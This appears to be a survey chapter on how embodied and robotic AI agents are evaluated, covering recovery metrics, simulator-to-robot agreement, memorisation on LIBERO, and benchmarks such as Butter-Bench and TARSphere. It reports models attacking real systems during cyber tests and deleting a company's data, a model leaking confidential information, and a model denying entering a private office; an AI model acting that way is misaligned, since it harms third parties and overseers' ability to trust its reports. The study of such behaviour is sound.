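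Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash took part in both tests. They were too cautious when choosing a safety response to a picture, but not cautious enough when carrying out an instruction with a robot. The hazards differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a written safety test can't replace watching what the model does. The written test is also lenient: an answer that proceeds with safeguards can pass with only half of the expected ones, and with a lithium battery, the missing safeguards may be the ones that matter.

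### Measuring recovery

Agents can differ greatly in how much work they need to correct a reversible mistake. *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026) proposes three measures and tests ten agent designs on 400 simulated household tasks. *Recovery cost* adds up the extra work, including planning, movement, lost progress and added risk, from the step where a run leaves its normal course to the step where it returns. The total is scaled by how much of the task remained. *Stability* measures how much an agent's behaviour changes when testers reword the instruction or slightly alter the conditions. *Stress capacity* is the most severe disturbance, on a scale from 0 to 1, at which the agent still works acceptably.

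Two of the designs, Reflexion and CoPAL, succeeded in 56.3% and 55.8% of tasks, but their recovery costs were 57.3 and 11.9. In a home, Reflexion's higher recovery cost would mean more failed grasps and more chances to break something. Recovery cost alone is not enough to rank the designs, because the one with the lowest, 6.5, succeeded in only 38.5% of tasks. Improving one measure also tended to worsen another. For example, one change cut recovery cost from 59.1 to 33.7 but lowered task completion from 0.887 to 0.819.

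The formula for recovery cost requires a step at which the run returns to normal, so it gives no value when a glass stays broken. *AquaMend* treats such cases separately. When a correction would require undoing an irreversible action, the agent calls for help, and the test assigns no finite cost to the repair. In 1,200 episodes with irreversible actions, four recovery methods each succeeded 50% of the time and called for help 50% of the time. Averaging these episodes with the reversible ones would have hidden the limit all four methods reached.

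Few tests had measured any of this by mid-2026. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works related to agents that keep information between tasks. Only 27 included a way to roll back a change, and none reported how often recovery from errors in stored information succeeded, or what resources it took. The robot benchmarks in the survey scored the agent's beliefs and whether it finished the task. None scored whether the agent checked a belief before an irreversible movement, or kept records good enough to trace a physical error to the belief that caused it. Ding and colleagues chose works on memory and stored state, so their survey does not cover all robot testing.

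Several later tests score recovery. *Compiling and Benchmarking Task-State Horizons for Embodied Agents* (2026) reports how often an agent notices and copes with a change that the testers make during the task. *AgentRoboCritic* (2026) follows 12,163 failed actions across 12 robot benchmarks and counts how many more actions the agent takes before a verified recovery. RoboDojo alone supplied 82% of those failures, so the pooled results mostly reflect that benchmark.

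Such rates show whether an agent recovered, not whether it could have. An agent may give up on a repairable mistake, or keep trying after one it cannot repair, such as breaking a glass. For software, *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) describes a direct test of whether the goal is still reachable. The testers replay a run up to some point, apply a known correct solution from there, and check whether the database ends up as it should. The result depends on the repair they try, and for coding agents two versions of the repair gave very different results. A simulator that can save its state would allow the same test for robots.

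### When a test reaches real systems

Software testers usually guard against irreversible damage by giving the agent a copy of the system, which they can delete and restore. This works only if the agent can't reach anything else. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic describes four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during tests. The models had to find a secret hidden on a fictional target machine. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

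In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target, downloading user data in bulk and deleting records. Resetting the test environment could restore the fictional machines, but not the company's data. In another incident, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful code in a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it.

The models responded differently to the evidence. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. None of the instructions had stated which systems the models were allowed to attack. When Anthropic replayed parts of the run with added signs that the attack was unauthorised, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. Claude Mythos 5 kept saying that it was in a simulation despite strong evidence that it was not, and in replays it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.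 An internal research model stopped as soon as it realised that its surroundings were real, but it carried on in most replays.

These incidents have two explanations, poor containment and the models' own behaviour, which call for different remedies. Ross McKerchar's *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, a post for the security company Sophos, treats the first three as containment failures, like an earlier case in which an OpenAI test agent reached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Anthropic agrees that proper isolation would have prevented its own incidents. It also first called them closer to operational failures, but after further analysis it concluded that the models had reasoned with a bias towards continuing and had acted recklessly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised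 actions. Isolation would not have helped there, because the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

Telling a model it is in a simulation does not contain it. Testers have to block the connection outside the model, check before each run that the block works, and state which systems are in scope. They also need a way to stop a run in progress, since the runs in these incidents lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably catch this behaviour. Monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Claude Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

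Searching old records is not enough either, because a search can miss incidents or find them months later. Anthropic first reviewed 141,006 runs and reported three incidents in July. That review missed some runs with internet access, and a fourth incident, from January, came to light only in August, more than half a year after it happened. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

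Testing safely for reckless behaviour requires a convincing imitation of the real world, which limits what the results can show. In Anthropic's simulation of the Claude Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, so the test can't show what they would do on a system they believed to be real.

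## Simulated worlds and real hardware

If a simulated robot smashes a mug, the tester can reload the saved starting state and run the episode again. The tester can also run many copies at once, give every model exactly the same scene, and read the mug's position from the simulator's memory instead of measuring it. But the simulator only approximates the mug, the floor and the light. A real robot has to cope with unmeasured friction, shifting sunlight, worn grippers and people who get in the way. Its starting scene also varies, because nobody puts the mug back in exactly the same place between episodes.

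Real episodes are scarce. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026), which compares three simulators with a real robot arm, used 11,800 simulated episodes and 1,115 real ones. *AutoEval* (2025) describes a way to automate tests on real robots, which cut the time people spent on testing by more than 99%. Automation doesn't make the robot faster, whereas a simulated arm can run at several times real speed on one consumer graphics card.

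### Measuring agreement

A simulator is good enough for choosing between two policies if the one that does better in simulation also does better on the robot, even if the simulated success rates don't match the real ones. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) introduced SIMPLER, a set of simulated arm tasks, in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*. They judged how well it meets this standard with the Pearson correlation, which earlier studies had used, and a new measure, mean maximum rank violation.

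Let *R*ᵢ be the real success rate of policy *i* and *S*ᵢ its simulated one, with averages *R̄* and *S̄* over all policies. The Pearson correlation is

*r* = Σ (*R*ᵢ − *R̄*)(*S*ᵢ − *S̄*) / √(Σ (*R*ᵢ − *R̄*)² × Σ (*S*ᵢ − *S̄*)²)

It is 1 when the points (*R*ᵢ, *S*ᵢ) lie exactly on a rising straight line and about 0 when there is no linear relationship. *Mean maximum rank violation* (MMRV) measures how badly the simulator misorders the policies. For each policy, the tester finds every other policy that the simulator puts on the wrong side of it, and takes the largest gap in real success rate among them, or 0 if there are none. MMRV is the average of these gaps over the *N* policies:

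MMRV = (1/*N*) Σᵢ maxⱼ |*R*ᵢ − *R*ⱼ| × *v*ᵢⱼ

where *v*ᵢⱼ is 1 if the simulator misorders policies *i* and *j*, and 0 otherwise. Lower is better.

Suppose three policies succeed 80%, 50% and 45% of the time on a real robot, and three simulators give these results:

| | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C | *r* | MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real robot | 80% | 50% | 45% | | |
| Simulator 1 | 60% | 30% | 40% | 0.89 | 0.03 |
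| Simulator 2 | 40% | 60% | 30% | −0.06 | 0.20 |
| Simulator 3 | 52% | 50% | 10% | 0.64 | 0 |

Simulator 1 puts C above B. Their real rates differ by 0.05, so B and C each contribute 0.05, A contributes 0, and the MMRV is 0.10 / 3, or about 0.03. Simulator 2 puts B above A. Their real rates differ by 0.30, so the MMRV is 0.60 / 3 = 0.20. A measure that uses only the order, such as Spearman's rank correlation, gives both simulators 0.5 because each swaps one neighbouring pair. But Simulator 2 would lead the developer to pick the wrong policy, while Simulator 1 only misorders two that are nearly equal. Simulator 3 ranks all three policies correctly but has a lower *r* than Simulator 1 because its points are further from a straight line.

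Neither *r* nor MMRV shows whether the simulated success rates match the real ones. A simulator that halved every real rate would still have a perfect *r* of 1 and a perfect MMRV of 0. Good scores therefore justify using a simulator to choose a policy, but not to predict how often that policy will fail on real hardware.

### How well simulators agree with robots

SIMPLER only approximates a real room. To match the real arm's movement, Li and colleagues replayed recorded commands in the simulator and adjusted the stiffness and damping of the simulated joints until the simulated arm followed the recorded path. To match the appearance, they put a photograph of the real scene behind the simulated objects and copied real colours and textures onto the objects and the arm.

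The robot arm's appearance strongly affected some policies. One of them, Octo-Base, never picked up a can when the simulated arm had its original colours, but succeeded 29.3% of the time with one of the corrected versions. When the researchers wrapped a real arm in gift paper, Octo-Base was again more sensitive to the change than another policy, RT-1-X.

Across six policies and three groups of tasks, SIMPLER had an average *r* of 0.924 and an MMRV of 0.056. Three of the six were the same policy at different stages of training, including the very beginning. This wide range of ability makes a high correlation easier to achieve, but developers more often have to choose between policies of similar ability.

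Later comparisons were less favourable. *AutoEval* found that SIMPLER's reliability depended on the policy. Open-π0, for example, did very poorly at putting a simulated eggplant in a sink but usually succeeded with a real one. The 2026 comparison ran five newer VLAs on nine tabletop tasks, varying the scene's appearance, the layout, the instruction's wording or the object to be handled.

| Simulator (June 2026) | Average *r* | Average MMRV |
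|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER | 0.402 | 0.128 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.725 | 0.060 |
| REALM | 0.785 | 0.030 |

The drop from 0.924 to 0.402 means that a correlation measured with one group of policies may not hold for another. It doesn't mean that SIMPLER got worse, because the policies, tasks and robot were all different. The results behind the averages also differ widely. VLA-Arena's ranking of the five policies matched the real one perfectly when the wording changed, but had no correlation with it when the appearance changed.

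*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* also checks whether policies fail for the same reasons in simulation and on real hardware. On the real arm, unfamiliar objects hurt performance most, followed by changes in layout. REALM reproduced this order, but in VLA-Arena, changes in layout hurt performance far more than unfamiliar objects did. A developer who relied on VLA-Arena might therefore work on the wrong weakness.

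Newer work on simulated scenes still uses these measures. *SimFoundry* (2026) reports both *r* and MMRV. *H2RBench* (2026) tests only four methods on each task, which is too few for a stable ranking, so it calculates correlations over all 16 pairs of a method and a task. However, a task that is easy in simulation is likely to be easy on real hardware too. That alone can produce a high pooled correlation, even if results in the simulator don't show which method is better at any one task. *H2RBench* also reports MMRV within tasks, which guards against this.

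The policies in the SIMPLER study and the 2026 comparison were networks trained on robot data, not general language models controlling a robot arm. Because agreement between simulated and real results depends on the policy, a simulator that ranks VLAs correctly may not rank language models correctly.

### Policies that memorise the test

In the 2026 comparison, agreement improved when the researchers first trained the policies a little in REALM, which raised *r* from 0.785 to 0.878. They warn that too much of this training fits a policy to fixed movements and hides how poorly it handles anything new.

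Many of the experiments described earlier used LIBERO, a collection of household tasks for a robot arm. It supplies 50 human demonstrations for each task, all in nearly the same layout, and the test scenes differ from the training scenes only by shifts too small to notice. A policy can therefore succeed by repeating a movement it learned, without finding the object or understanding the instruction.

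In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested for this by altering the scenes. Three well-known VLAs that scored above 90% on the original tasks scored at or near zero under several of the changes. When the researchers replaced a bottle of salad dressing with a can of alphabet soup, a policy told to pick up the dressing grasped the soup. When they removed the bottle, the policy closed its gripper where the bottle usually stood. It made nearly the same movement when the instruction was "xxx".

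*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests ten policies under seven kinds of change. The table gives success rates for three of the policies.

| Policy (October 2025) | Original | Camera moved | Arm starts in another pose | Instruction reworded | Objects added or moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 37.2% | 81.5% | 77.1% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% | 6.6% | 61.0% | 70.4% |
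| UniVLA | 95.2% | 4.3% | 50.3% | 71.8% | 34.3% |

The last column combines two changes. Adding objects to the table did little harm to several policies, including π0, but moving the target did much more. This is one reason π0 kept 70.4% here even though it scored zero in every position test in *LIBERO-PRO*.

A small drop in success when instructions are reworded can also be misleading. OpenVLA-OFT seemed to handle rewording well, but on one group of tasks it did about as well with no instruction at all. When Fei and colleagues asked for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, the policies mostly kept doing the original task, and success fell almost to zero. A policy that ignores its instructions can pass a test that only rephrases them, so testers also need to change the instructions in ways that require a different action.

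An average over all the changes can hide the problem again. OpenVLA averages 52% on *LIBERO-PRO*, although it never succeeds when objects swap places or the task changes. *RageVLA* (Singh and Kanjilal, 2026) points out that a memorised movement still works when only the wording or the look of an object changes, and these easy cases raise the average.

Part of the reported collapse may come from a fault in the test. In *LIBERO-PRO*'s changed tasks, the usual software takes the instruction from the name of the task file, which still describes the old task, so the policy receives the old instruction but is scored on the new task. In an independent rerun, the VLA π0.5 succeeded in 4% of the changed tasks with the old instruction and 26% with the right one. Nobody has established which instruction the policies on the public leaderboard received. The fault does not affect the position tests. On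 the group of those tests that Singh and Kanjilal reran, π0.5 got nearly the same low score as on the leaderboard.

In another set of *LIBERO-PRO* tests, which move the target by 7 to 35 cm, half the episodes at the largest distance were impossible to complete, mostly because the object was out of reach or the basket was off the table.

Better training data can remove much of the weakness. Singh and Kanjilal randomly rearranged the objects in LIBERO's demonstrations and trained a small policy that receives a list of the objects it detects and their positions. A larger version averaged 73% on *LIBERO-PRO* (November 2026), compared with 53% for the best earlier VLA. The smaller version succeeded 86.5% of the time when the target was 28 cm from its usual place along one axis of the table, compared with 10.5% for π0.5. To check that the policy was not just replaying a larger stock of movements,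 they gave it correct camera images but shuffled the list of positions. Its success rate on the original scenes fell from 96.5% to 21.5%, so it was acting on the positions it received. All of these tests were simulated and used LIBERO's own objects.

*Recompose and Refine Latent Reasoning Flows for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a method that raised success on *LIBERO-Plus* from 80.2% to 88.4% when the camera was moved. Success stayed low when the arm started in a different pose, rising only from 36.3% to 36.6%.

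MolmoAct, the VLA that language models supervised in the Embody experiments, scores almost nothing on *LIBERO-PRO* when objects swap places. The supervisors that accepted its proposals on the standard tasks were therefore deferring to a policy that had probably memorised those scenes, which helps to explain why MolmoAct scored zero on the three new ones. A general language model hasn't been trained repeatedly on LIBERO's movements, so it has fewer memorised movements to repeat. GPT-6 Astra scored its 92% in *Embodied Skill Bench* on altered tasks like those in *LIBERO-PRO*.

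Test designers can make memorisation harder by changing what the agent sees between practice and scoring. In its simulated humanoid test, Artificial Analysis changes the room, the lighting and details of the task. NVIDIA's *RoboLab* tests policies trained only on real data, and its task library keeps growing. These policies can't have memorised the simulated scenes, but they also lack the small amount of simulator training that improved agreement between simulated and real results in REALM, so a low score may partly reflect the unfamiliar look of the simulator.

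### Butter-Bench

Simulators of tabletop tasks usually leave out people. In October 2025, Sharrock and colleagues at Andon Labs built Butter-Bench around people. Their robot, a TurtleBot 4, had an iRobot base, a camera, a laser scanner and a tray, but no arms. It had to deliver butter to a colleague in an office.

Many robot companies use a language model to plan and a vision-language-action model (VLA) to move the robot's limbs. Sharrock and colleagues wanted to test the planning alone, so they chose a robot simple enough to need no VLA. The language model could make the robot drive a given distance, turn, take photographs, go to a point on a map and dock at its charger. It could also look at the map and exchange messages with people. Standard navigation software handled the route and avoided obstacles.

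Each of six models attempted each task five times. Three people who knew neither the tasks nor the office did the same tasks remotely with the same tools.

| Task | What the robot had to do | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Drive from the charger to the exit and find some packages | 100% | 100% |
| Infer | Say which package probably contained the butter | 80% | 100% |
| Absence | Notice that the recipient had left their desk, then ask or keep looking | 0% | 100% |
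| Wait | Stay until the recipient confirmed taking the butter | 20% | 67% |
| Plan | Reach the kitchen in moves of at most 4 metres | 60% | 100% |
| Whole delivery | Collect the butter, deliver it and return to the charger within 15 minutes | 40% | 100% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best average, 40%, compared with 95% for people. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 37%, GPT-5 30%, Gemini ER 1.5 27%, Grok 4 23% and Llama 4 Maverick 7%. With 30 episodes per model, the top two are one episode apart. Gemini ER 1.5 did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro despite extra training for robots. These are 2025 results and all six models are long out of date, so the 40% is not an estimate of what models can do now.

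The traces help explain some of the scores. Grok 4 sent the robot back to its charger six seconds after announcing the delivery, before anybody could take the butter. The researchers judged that Claude Opus 4.1's 60% on the planning task was mostly luck. The models kept choosing points in a straight line through the walls, and the failed attempts sometimes let the robot drift around a corner until it was within 4 metres of the kitchen. In the package task, Claude Opus 4.1 suspected the right package, went to look more closely and got lost. The test counted this as a failure, although checking before answering is often sensible.

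Planning was also not fully separated from movement, because models still had to judge small movements. One model drove the robot over the edge of some stairs while trying to photograph them to warn people.

Real equipment also produced an unplanned situation during development, when the charger malfunctioned while the battery was running down and Claude Sonnet 3.5 filled pages with theatrical declarations of an emergency. Newer models did not repeat this. The researchers based a test on the accident, offering to fix the charger if the model shared confidential information from an open laptop. Claude Opus 4.1 sent a picture of the screen, possibly without recognising that the information was confidential. GPT-5 declined to share the text but told them where the laptop was.

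### Project Fetch

A model can also contribute to robotics by programming a robot it has never used. *Project Fetch* (2025) describes an experiment from August 2025 in which Anthropic randomly divided eight of its employees, none of them robotics experts, into two teams of four. Each team had a four-legged robot, but only one team could use Claude. Both had a day to make their robot fetch a beach ball, first with the manufacturer's controller, then through a program they had written, and finally without human control.

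The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, and the team without it completed six. On the four programming tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took 181 minutes and the team without it took 361. Most of the advantage came from connecting to the robot and its sensors, where the team without Claude eventually needed a hint from the organisers. The team without Claude wrote its control program faster, but the program from the team with Claude was easier to use because it showed live video.

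The day also showed that simple mistakes matter more on hardware. The team with Claude told its robot to walk at one metre per second for five seconds when the other team's table was less than five metres away, and an organiser had to grab the robot. It also trained its ball detector to look for green, which worked until the green ball was on green artificial grass.

The experiment had only two teams and lasted one day, so it can't give a reliable estimate of how much Claude helps, but it provided times to compare later models against. Claude Opus 4.1, the model the team used, could not do the work alone because it got stuck connecting to the robot.

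In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) repeated the programming tasks in June 2026 with Claude Opus 4.7 working by itself. A researcher plugged in the laptop, entered the first prompt, and approved commands and each move to the next task. Claude Opus 4.7 took 9 minutes 35 seconds to complete the four tasks, averaged over three trials. The team with Claude had taken about 19 times as long, and the team without it 38 times as long. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote 1,045 lines of code, compared with 10,309 from the team with Claude.

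These ratios compare the model with beginners, not professional robot programmers. They also leave out some of the original work, including using the physical controller and the time a person would have needed to bring the ball back with the program Claude Opus 4.7 wrote.

Claude Opus 4.7 still could not make the robot fetch the ball by itself. Its program moved the robot behind the ball and knocked the ball towards the starting point, but could not control it well enough to get it there. People steering by hand could fetch the ball after some practice, because they noticed when it was rolling off course and corrected their next push. A researcher with more robotics experience wrote a program that fetched the ball. The model's speed on the other tasks is therefore good evidence that it could connect to and program unfamiliar hardware, but not that it could control a moving object.

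### An exam built from jobs

Robots' Last Exam, which opened to the public on 28 November 2026, uses tasks from paid jobs, such as making milk tea or a latte and scanning goods at a till, rather than tasks like fetching a ball or passing the butter. According to Sina Tech's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026), the exam's makers chose 5,070 candidate tasks using O*NET, a database of occupations, and worked out the details from staff handbooks, recipes, equipment manuals and videos of people at work.

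The exam takes place in a simulation that models how machines and materials behave as well as how they look. The till records an item only if the barcode is in view when the agent presses the scanner's button, and loose coffee powder becomes firm under pressure. The agent gets an order without step-by-step instructions, and the checker inspects the result and some necessary conditions along the way. The makers included a job only after a reference agent with access to the simulator's internal state had completed it, which guards against impossible tasks like those in *LIBERO-PRO*.

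Nine models attempted 16 complete jobs in two ways. With two free-floating grippers and a movable camera, Claude Fable 5.2 completed five jobs, Claude Opus 5.5 two and GPT-6.2 Astra one. With a simulated two-armed mobile robot, whose joints limit where the hands can go, no model completed any. This suggests that the robot's body caused much of the difficulty, though most models completed few or no jobs even with the free grippers. Each model had one run per job, so the order of the top three is uncertain. Claude Fable 5.2 was also slow, averaging about five hours per job.

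The makers also tested 80 single steps, each from a correct starting state. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 48.75% of these but only 12.5% of the whole jobs. Sina Tech attributes the difference to small errors that carry over, such as coffee powder that the agent did not press firmly enough. But the drop would be at least as large even if no errors carried over. If the 80 steps make up the 16 jobs, the average job has five steps, and multiplying a 48.75% success rate across five steps predicts that about 3% of jobs will succeed.

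To compare the simulation with reality, the makers had GPT-6 Astra write programs for pouring water, wiping a whiteboard and lifting a rubbish bag, and debug them in the simulator. They then ran the debugged programs on a real two-armed robot. The programs succeeded 85.6% of the time, and the success rate for each task was 8 to 13 percentage points lower than in simulation. This comparison measures the size of the gap directly, which *r* and MMRV do not. But all the programs came from one model, so the comparison can't show whether the simulator ranks models correctly, and the three short tasks don't test whether small physical inaccuracies build up over a job that lasts for hours.

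## Deciding whether the task was done

A program can often judge whether a task was done in simulation, but with a real robot, a person or a second model usually has to look at the scene. The score depends on who or what checks and on the scoring rules, such as whether a half-finished task earns half the points.

An agent's own report is the easiest way to check whether it did a task, but agents sometimes deny what they have done. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, December 2026) tested Claude models in six everyday situations, both as written hypotheticals and with the model controlling a simulated robot. The models were nearly always honest in the hypotheticals. With the robot, Claude Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office in 62 of 100 simulations, although it knew or suspected that it had. The researchers designed the experiments to bring out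 failures, so this result doesn't estimate how often such denials happen in ordinary use, but it is a good reason not to rely on the agent's report when judging whether the task was done.

### What each kind of checker can miss

A program that checks the state of the world gives the same result every time and costs almost nothing per episode. It can also measure things nobody could judge by eye, such as whether a nail has gone 7.5 cm into a block. But it tests only the conditions its author thought of. For example, one task in LIBERO-Agent, the benchmark by Diao and colleagues, is to put a test tube upright in a rack. The program checks that the tube is within 1.8 cm of the slot, at the right height, nearly still, and within about 14 degrees of vertical. It does not check which end is up, so an upside-down tube can pass. No agent has passed this check in the published runs, so the flaw has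 not changed any scores yet.

Outside a simulator, a program can read only what a sensor or a database records. That is often enough for a software agent, whose task may be to change a database, but it helps little in judging whether a robot has unfolded a T-shirt. The company XDOF has people judge its Ember-0 test, in which a real two-armed robot attempts 16 tasks 30 times each. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that six stations working in parallel can run all 480 episodes in a day, and that people label the sub-steps, failed grasps and collisions. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 19.6% of the time, and two months later, in November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra reached 41.2%. It also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier valid attempts.

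An unfolded T-shirt has no single correct position, so a person can recognise one far more easily than a programmer can define it. But human grading is less consistent. Two graders may disagree about how flat the shirt must be, and one who knows which model is controlling the robot may grade it more generously. People also can't see how much water went into a pot or how hard a gripper squeezed. Testers can reduce these problems by writing down the criteria, hiding the model's name, and having a second person grade some of the same recordings.

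A vision-language model, which takes in pictures as well as text, could judge the recordings instead. It is cheaper than a person and, unlike a program, needs no access to the state. But a hand can hide whether a part is fully seated, and a judge that receives one frame a second can miss a collision that lasts a tenth of a second. The model may also misread what it sees. GPT-5.5 failed most of the picture tasks in *An Exam for Active Observers*. Using the same model for the judge and the agent is a particular worry, because the judge may repeat the agent's mistakes, such as taking a reflection for a table.

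### How closely an automatic judge follows people

*TARSphere* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark with a simulated humanoid robot in homes and commercial spaces. The robot either finds something out and reports it to someone, or fetches an object and hands it over. The simulator checks the physical steps, and a fixed "semantic judge" grades the agent's plan and report for meaning.

The researchers compared this judge's scores with those of human graders on 180 episodes. The correlation was 0.88 for plans and 0.92 for reports, or 0.86 and 0.91 when calculated from the rankings alone.

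These figures are high, but as with simulators, a high correlation does not mean that the scores match. Suppose people give three plans 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and the judge gives them 0.6, 0.75 and 0.9. The correlation is 1, but with a pass mark of 0.7, people pass one plan and the judge passes two. A tester who uses a judge to decide pass or fail therefore needs to know how often it passes episodes that people fail, and how often it fails episodes that people pass.

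The comparison is also limited to plans and reports. Grading a paragraph is easier than working out from a video whether a dish is resting in a rack or leaning against it, so these correlations don't show that a judge can grade video reliably.

### Credit for part of a task

*TARSphere* divides each episode into five stages: understanding the task, seeing the target, getting the object or answer, seeing the recipient, and completing the delivery. Progress is the average over the stages,

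Progress = (1/5) Σᵢ *g*ᵢ *q*ᵢ

where *g*ᵢ is 1 if the evidence for stage *i* counts and 0 otherwise, and *q*ᵢ is its quality from 0 to 1. Plans and reports can earn fractions, whereas a grasp either happened or did not.

Suppose the judge scores the robot's plan 0.9, and the robot then sees the object, grasps it and finds the recipient, but falls over before the handover. Its progress is (0.9 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0) / 5 = 0.78, and its success is 0. Losing the object, or a fall that ends the episode, always sets success to 0, but the robot keeps the progress it had earned. An agent that falls at the last step therefore scores higher on progress than one that falls at the first, although both fail the task.

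The table gives some of the results for the tasks that end in a report, averaged over six conditions (October 2026).

| Model | Progress | Success | Episodes with a collision | Episodes with a fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67.2% | 40.6% | 84% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 51.3% | 16.9% | 93% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 50.4% | 15.0% | 87% | 16% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 36.8% | 0% | 88% | 9% |

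Qwen3.8-27B earned more than a third of the available credit for progress without completing any episodes. Partial credit is useful for comparing agents that rarely succeed, but on its own it can overstate the ability of an agent that does only the easy opening steps. Qwen3.8-27B also fell least often, probably because it made only about 18 decisions per episode, compared with 39 to 55 for the others in the table.

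A task can still count as done despite ordinary collisions. On the fetching tasks, Gemini 3.8 Flash succeeded 47.8% of the time but collided with something in 98% of episodes. If any contact had counted as failure, its success rate would have been at most about 2%. Either rule is defensible, because collisions range from brushing a door frame to knocking somebody down, but readers need the collision figures to interpret the success rate.

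### Order, and the moment of judging

Suppose a robot stacks three blocks into a tower and then knocks the top one off as it withdraws its hand. A checker that stops the episode as soon as the third block is in place records a success. Waiting until the robot has finished would lead the checker to record a failure, which is the right result if the task was to leave a tower standing.

In two of LIBERO-Agent's hardest tasks, the agent has to arrange a cooking area to meet five conditions, such as a pan on the stove and an open microwave. It may meet them in any order, but it gets no credit for a condition that was true earlier and is false at the end. This matters in practice because one stage can interfere with another, for example by blocking access to a door or disturbing something already in position. Diao and colleagues examined the five hardest tasks stage by stage and found such interference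 in 52.9% of the stages that GPT-6 Astra reached and failed.

Judging only the end has its own blind spot, as with the apple that touches a dirty plate before the robot wipes it. Several LIBERO-Agent checkers therefore keep a record of events:

- To put away the butter, the robot must open and close three drawers in order before it returns to the one that already holds something.
- To find the heaviest of three identical mugs, it must lift all three. Without this rule, a guess would be right a third of the time.
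- To rearrange three bowls, it must never let one touch the table.
- To drive in a nail, it must strike the nail with the hammer, so pushing it in with the gripper does not count.

Such rules need a justification in the task. If the user doesn't care which drawer comes first, an ordering rule can count a good solution as a failure.

The correct outcome can also change during an episode. In some *TARSphere* tasks, someone changes the request partway through, and the checker compares the robot's action with the request in force at that moment. On the reporting tasks, Gemini 3.8 Flash succeeded 60.0% of the time in the basic version and 16.7% of the time when the request changed.

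### Efficiency

Two robots that both deliver the mug may take very different routes. Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, proposed a measure that combines success with distance, called success weighted by path length:

SPL = (1/*N*) Σᵢ *S*ᵢ ℓᵢ / max(*p*ᵢ, ℓᵢ)

Here *N* is the number of episodes, *S*ᵢ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, ℓᵢ is the length of the shortest route, and *p*ᵢ is the distance the robot travelled.

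Suppose the shortest route to the mug is 10 metres and the robot tries three times. It arrives after 12.5 metres on the first try and 20 metres on the second, and gets lost on the third. The tries score 10/12.5 = 0.8, 10/20 = 0.5 and 0. Success weighted by path length (SPL) is the average of these scores, 1.3 / 3, or about 0.43, although the robot succeeded two times out of three.

SPL penalizes a robot for having to search. If a cup is equally likely to be in either of two rooms, each 5 metres from the start in opposite directions, a robot that tries the wrong room first walks 15 metres and scores 0.33. Even an ideal searcher averages only 0.67. SPL also doesn't count time, so a robot can stand still for ten minutes without lowering its score.

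*TARSphere* instead divides the distance travelled by the length of a planned route and averages this ratio over successful episodes only. On this measure, GPT-5.6 Terra was the most efficient model on basic reporting tasks, at 1.17, compared with 1.31 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. But GPT-5.6 Terra succeeded in only 23.3% of those episodes, or about seven runs, which may have been the easy ones. Dividing each model's success rate by its ratio gives a rough equivalent of SPL, about 0.20 for GPT-5.6 Terra and 0.46 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. An efficiency figure that leaves out failures should always be reported with the success rate.

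### LIBERO-Agent

LIBERO-Agent separately tests finding the right object, moving it, and combining many movements. Its main set has 30 tasks, ten for each ability. The perception tasks need only simple movements but are difficult because the model must choose the right target, such as the striped object or the upright marker. The short tasks name the object and test the movement, such as opening a drawer (easy) or turning a stove knob (hard). The long tasks combine several stages, and the hard ones may need insight, such as using a seesaw to lift an object that is out of reach.

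Seven agents attempted each task three times from the same starting state. A task counts as done only if all three runs succeed. For long tasks, the score is taken from the run that completed the fewest stages. The table gives the results for September 2026.

| Agent | Target identified | Perception tasks done | Short, easy | Short, hard | Long, easy | Long, hard | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
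| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 100% | 100% | 40% | 50% | 22% | 45.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 80% | 60% | 0% | 16.7% | 0% | 19.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 90% | 60% | 40% | 0% | 16.7% | 0% | 15.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90% | 10% | 40% | 0% | 16.7% | 0% | 10.8 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 90% | 30% | 20% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 10.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 90% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 5.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4.5 |

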